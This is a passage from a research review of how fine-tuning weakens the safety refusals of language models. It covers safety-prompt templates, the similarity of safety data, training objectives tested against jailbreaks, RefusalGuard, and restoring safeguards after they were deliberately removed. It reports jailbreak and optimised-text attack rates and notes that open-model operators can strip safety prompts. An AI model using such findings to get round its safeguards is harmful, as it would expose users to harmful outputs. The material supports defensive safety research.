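Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, repeated the Alpaca experiment and found that Llama 2-Chat got no better at following instructions, so a developer would have had little reason to fine-tune it that way. They then used tasks on which fine-tuning does help, such as the school maths problems in GSM8K, and studied the effect of the prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds a user's message.

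Some templates include a safety prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful answers. Developers normally use the same template in training and deployment so that the model receives familiar input. The researchers tried every combination of training and deployment templates for Llama 2-Chat 7B. They measured safety on DirectHarm4, a set of 400 direct harmful requests of kinds that fine-tuned models often answer. They counted an answer as harmful only if GPT-4 gave it the worst score.

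| Safety prompt in training | Safety prompt in use | Maths accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | No | 20.3% | 2.8% |
| No fine-tuning | Yes | 6.5% | 0% |
| No | No | 33.4% | 11.0% |
| Yes | Yes | 33.5% | 18.1% |
| Yes | No | 31.6% | 6.8% |
| No | Yes | 30.0% | 1.1% |

Using the safety prompt both during and after fine-tuning gave the least safe model. Fine-tuning without the prompt and adding it afterwards gave the safest fine-tuned model, though its maths accuracy was about 3 points lower. A plausible explanation is that fine-tuning mainly changes how the model behaves under the template it trains with. If the safety prompt appears before thousands of maths problems that the model should simply answer, it may stop working as a signal to be careful. Lyu and colleagues say their understanding of the effect is quite limited.

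The pattern also held for GPT-3.5 Turbo. It gave harmful answers to 27% of the requests when the safety prompt was present in both training and use, compared with 4.5% when the prompt was present only in use. The results also depended on the test. The Llama model trained and used without the safety prompt gave harmful answers to 11% of DirectHarm4 requests but only 0.3% of AdvBench requests, so a developer who ran only AdvBench would have seen almost no problem.

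Safety examples worked much better here than they had for GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca. Adding Bianchi and colleagues' examples to the maths data, with no safety prompt at any point, cut harmful answers on DirectHarm4 from 11% to 0.25%. But DirectHarm4's requests closely resemble the added examples. The original model answered 4% of 100 harmful requests that the researchers wrote in the style of school maths problems. The maths-tuned model answered 22%, and the one trained with added safety examples still answered 14%. Using the safety prompt only after training lowered this rate to 4–5%, with or without the added examples.

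Under an attack that used optimised text, the model with the safety prompt added after training still gave harmful answers 15% of the time, compared with 2% before fine-tuning. This method also requires the operator to control the template, and anyone who runs an open model can remove the safety prompt.

### Similarity between the safety data and the later data

The choice of harmless examples also affects how much safety a model loses, as *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025; published at ACL 2026), Hsiung, Pang and colleagues asked whether the original safety data matters too. Meta keeps Llama 2-Chat's safety data private, so the researchers built their own assistants from the Llama 2 base models, teaching them safety from examples alone. The training data combined 52,000 ordinary conversations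 with up to 7,774 harmful prompts and Llama 2-Chat's answers to them.

For each later task, the researchers ranked the safety examples by how closely their internal representations resembled those of the task data. They trained one model on the 1,000 or 5,000 most similar examples, another on the least similar, and a third on a random selection. Then they fine-tuned all three on the task and measured the share of unsafe answers to harmful requests. The harmless tasks were Alpaca and SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries. The table shows results with 5,000 safety examples.

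| Model and later data | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| 7B, Alpaca with 3% safety examples | 27.7% | 23.0% | 17.3% |
| 7B, SAMSum | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| 13B, Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| 13B, SAMSum | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |

The paper's headline result is that low similarity reduces harmfulness by up to 10.33% (in percentage points). This is the largest gap on the harmless tasks, and it appears for both the 7B model on Alpaca with added safety examples and the 13B model on SAMSum. Without the added examples, the 7B model's gap on Alpaca was 5 points, which could be due to chance in a test of about 300 prompts. Still, the least similar data gave a safer model than the most similar data in all 16 comparisons on these tasks, although random data didn't always fall between the two.

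Hsiung and colleagues think that safety learned from a narrow set of examples is easy to overwrite with data of the same kind. A company that fine-tunes models for customers could therefore compare each customer's data with the safety data used for each of its models, and start from the model whose safety data is least similar. But the amount of safety data mattered at least as much. When trained on all 7,774 safety examples, the 7B model gave unsafe answers to 32.3% of requests after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a lower rate than with any selection of 5,000.

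This 32.3% is higher than the 16.1% that Qi and colleagues measured after fine-tuning the real Llama 2-Chat on Alpaca. The difference is only weak evidence that preference-trained refusals last longer, because the two studies used different judges and training settings. A proper test would put an example-trained model and a preference-trained one through the same later fine-tuning.

### Does the later training objective matter?

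Vennemeyer and colleagues varied the objective of the later training instead. They started with models that had already learned to behave as safe assistants, and fine-tuned them on maths, engineering, legal and cybersecurity questions. Besides supervised fine-tuning, DPO and ORPO, they tried three less common objectives:

- KL-regularised fine-tuning adds a penalty for moving away from the original model.
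- Conditional fine-tuning puts a label, such as "safe", before each prompt in training and in use.
- Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to half the training prompts, so that the model connects such behaviour with being asked for it.

The table gives the success rate of five fixed jailbreaks against Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over several amounts of training, with 95% confidence intervals.

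| Objective | Maths (GSM8K) | Engineering | Legal | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 8.5 ± 1.2% | 11.9 ± 1.8% | 12.3 ± 1.9% | 12.4 ± 1.7% |
| DPO | 9.1 ± 1.3% | 10.9 ± 1.7% | 12.3 ± 1.8% | 11.6 ± 1.7% |
| ORPO | 6.8 ± 1.0% | 11.5 ± 1.7% | 11.9 ± 1.8% | 11.5 ± 1.7% |
| KL-regularised | 11.5 ± 1.6% | 11.0 ± 1.7% | 12.0 ± 1.8% | 11.7 ± 1.7% |
| Conditional | 9.5 ± 1.4% | 10.8 ± 1.7% | 12.3 ± 1.8% | 11.8 ± 1.8% |
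| Inoculation | 10.1 ± 1.4% | 12.4 ± 1.8% | 11.8 ± 1.7% | 11.2 ± 1.7% |

These averages don't support the paper's claim that supervised fine-tuning and DPO "consistently exhibit higher vulnerability across domains". On maths, supervised fine-tuning had the second-lowest rate and KL-regularised fine-tuning the highest. On engineering, DPO had the second-lowest rate. Outside maths, all the intervals overlap.

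The researchers' main claim is that the objectives gave similar results up to about 50,000 tokens of training but diverged at 200,000 or more, with supervised fine-tuning and DPO becoming vulnerable fastest. An average over all amounts of training could hide this late difference, and ORPO's low average on maths fits the claim. The KL result is harder to explain. If every objective starts at about the same rate and KL-regularised training becomes vulnerable more slowly than supervised training, the KL average should be lower than the supervised one, but it is 3 points higher.

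The paper's formulas add some doubt about what the researchers compared. The DPO loss as printed leaves out the reference model, so it doesn't tie the model to its starting point. The KL term has a minus sign, which would reward the model for moving away. Both may be misprints. The training data also differed, since DPO and ORPO received unsafe answers as rejected examples. Any advantage for ORPO could come partly from this extra safety signal, though DPO had it too and gained little.

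Because every model in this study had already had safety training, the results can show how different objectives affect existing safety, but not which objective is best at making a model safe in the first place. Even a clear win for ORPO here would not mean that refusals learned from examples are weaker.

### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, try to protect the parts of a model's internal state that produce refusals. They first find several refusal directions in the original model. During fine-tuning, they leave its weights alone and train small edits to its activations, using the loss

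loss = task loss + λ × (size of the edit along the refusal directions)²

If refusal lay along the first of two axes, an edit of (2, 5) would have a penalty of 4λ and an edit of (0, 5) would have none. The model can therefore learn the task without penalty as long as the edits have no component along the refusal directions.

The table compares RefusalGuard with ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on harmless data. The safety figures are averages over AdvBench, DirectHarm4 and JailbreakBench, and each cell lists the LoRA result first, then RefusalGuard's.

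| Model and task | Attack success rate | Answers rated most harmful | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, maths | 42% → 6% | 48% → 29% | 78.0% → 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 36% → 4% | 42% → 26% | 81.0% → 79.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical questions | 35% → 5% | 41% → 26% | 79.2% → 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general instructions | 37% → 5% | 43% → 27% | 82.7% → 80.4% |

RefusalGuard lowers accuracy by 2 to 4 points, and the two measures of its safety conflict. Only about 5% of attacks succeed, which suggests that it solves most of the problem, yet more than a quarter of answers are among the most harmful. It is unclear how both can be true. Lyu and colleagues define attack success as the share of answers with the worst score, and by a measure like that RefusalGuard removes well under half of the harm.

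The LoRA results also look unusually bad. When Vennemeyer and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune the same Llama model on the same maths data, jailbreaks succeeded 8.5% of the time, rather than 36%. Different tests and amounts of training could explain the gap, but the gap makes it hard to predict how much RefusalGuard would help another developer.

### Restoring safety afterwards

A company that receives a model from someone else can't control how it was fine-tuned, but it can repeat the safety training. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to do this on versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B after training meant to remove their safeguards. The training data for the repair was 950 preference pairs covering 19 kinds of harm. Four supervised methods, which differ in the small set of weights they train, used only the safe answers, while DPO and ORPO used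 the full pairs. Three classifiers then voted on whether the models' answers to 1,900 harmful questions were safe.

DPO generally restored the most safety to Llama 3.1, except in versions whose safeguards the researchers had removed with LoRA or a close variant. It also damaged general ability the most, as measured by tests of knowledge, maths and reasoning. Most methods did little to improve the safety of Gemma 2. Many Gemma versions had kept their safeguards, and retraining those versions sometimes made them less safe.

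Zhang and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning and ORPO overfit to the wording of the safe answers, whereas DPO learns only that one answer is safer than the other. The comparison is some evidence for preference training, since the methods used the same prompts. But ORPO used the same rejected answers as DPO and restored less safety, so rejected answers alone don't explain DPO's better result. The supervised methods also used a learning rate almost seven times that of DPO and ORPO, which could have encouraged overfitting. The study didn't include RLHF. Its test questions were direct requests, so the results don't show how well the restored refusals would resist jailbreaks.

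Researchers removed and restored Llama 3.1's safeguards five times, using ORPO throughout. The restored model tended to become less safe from one round to the next, and its general ability declined modestly.
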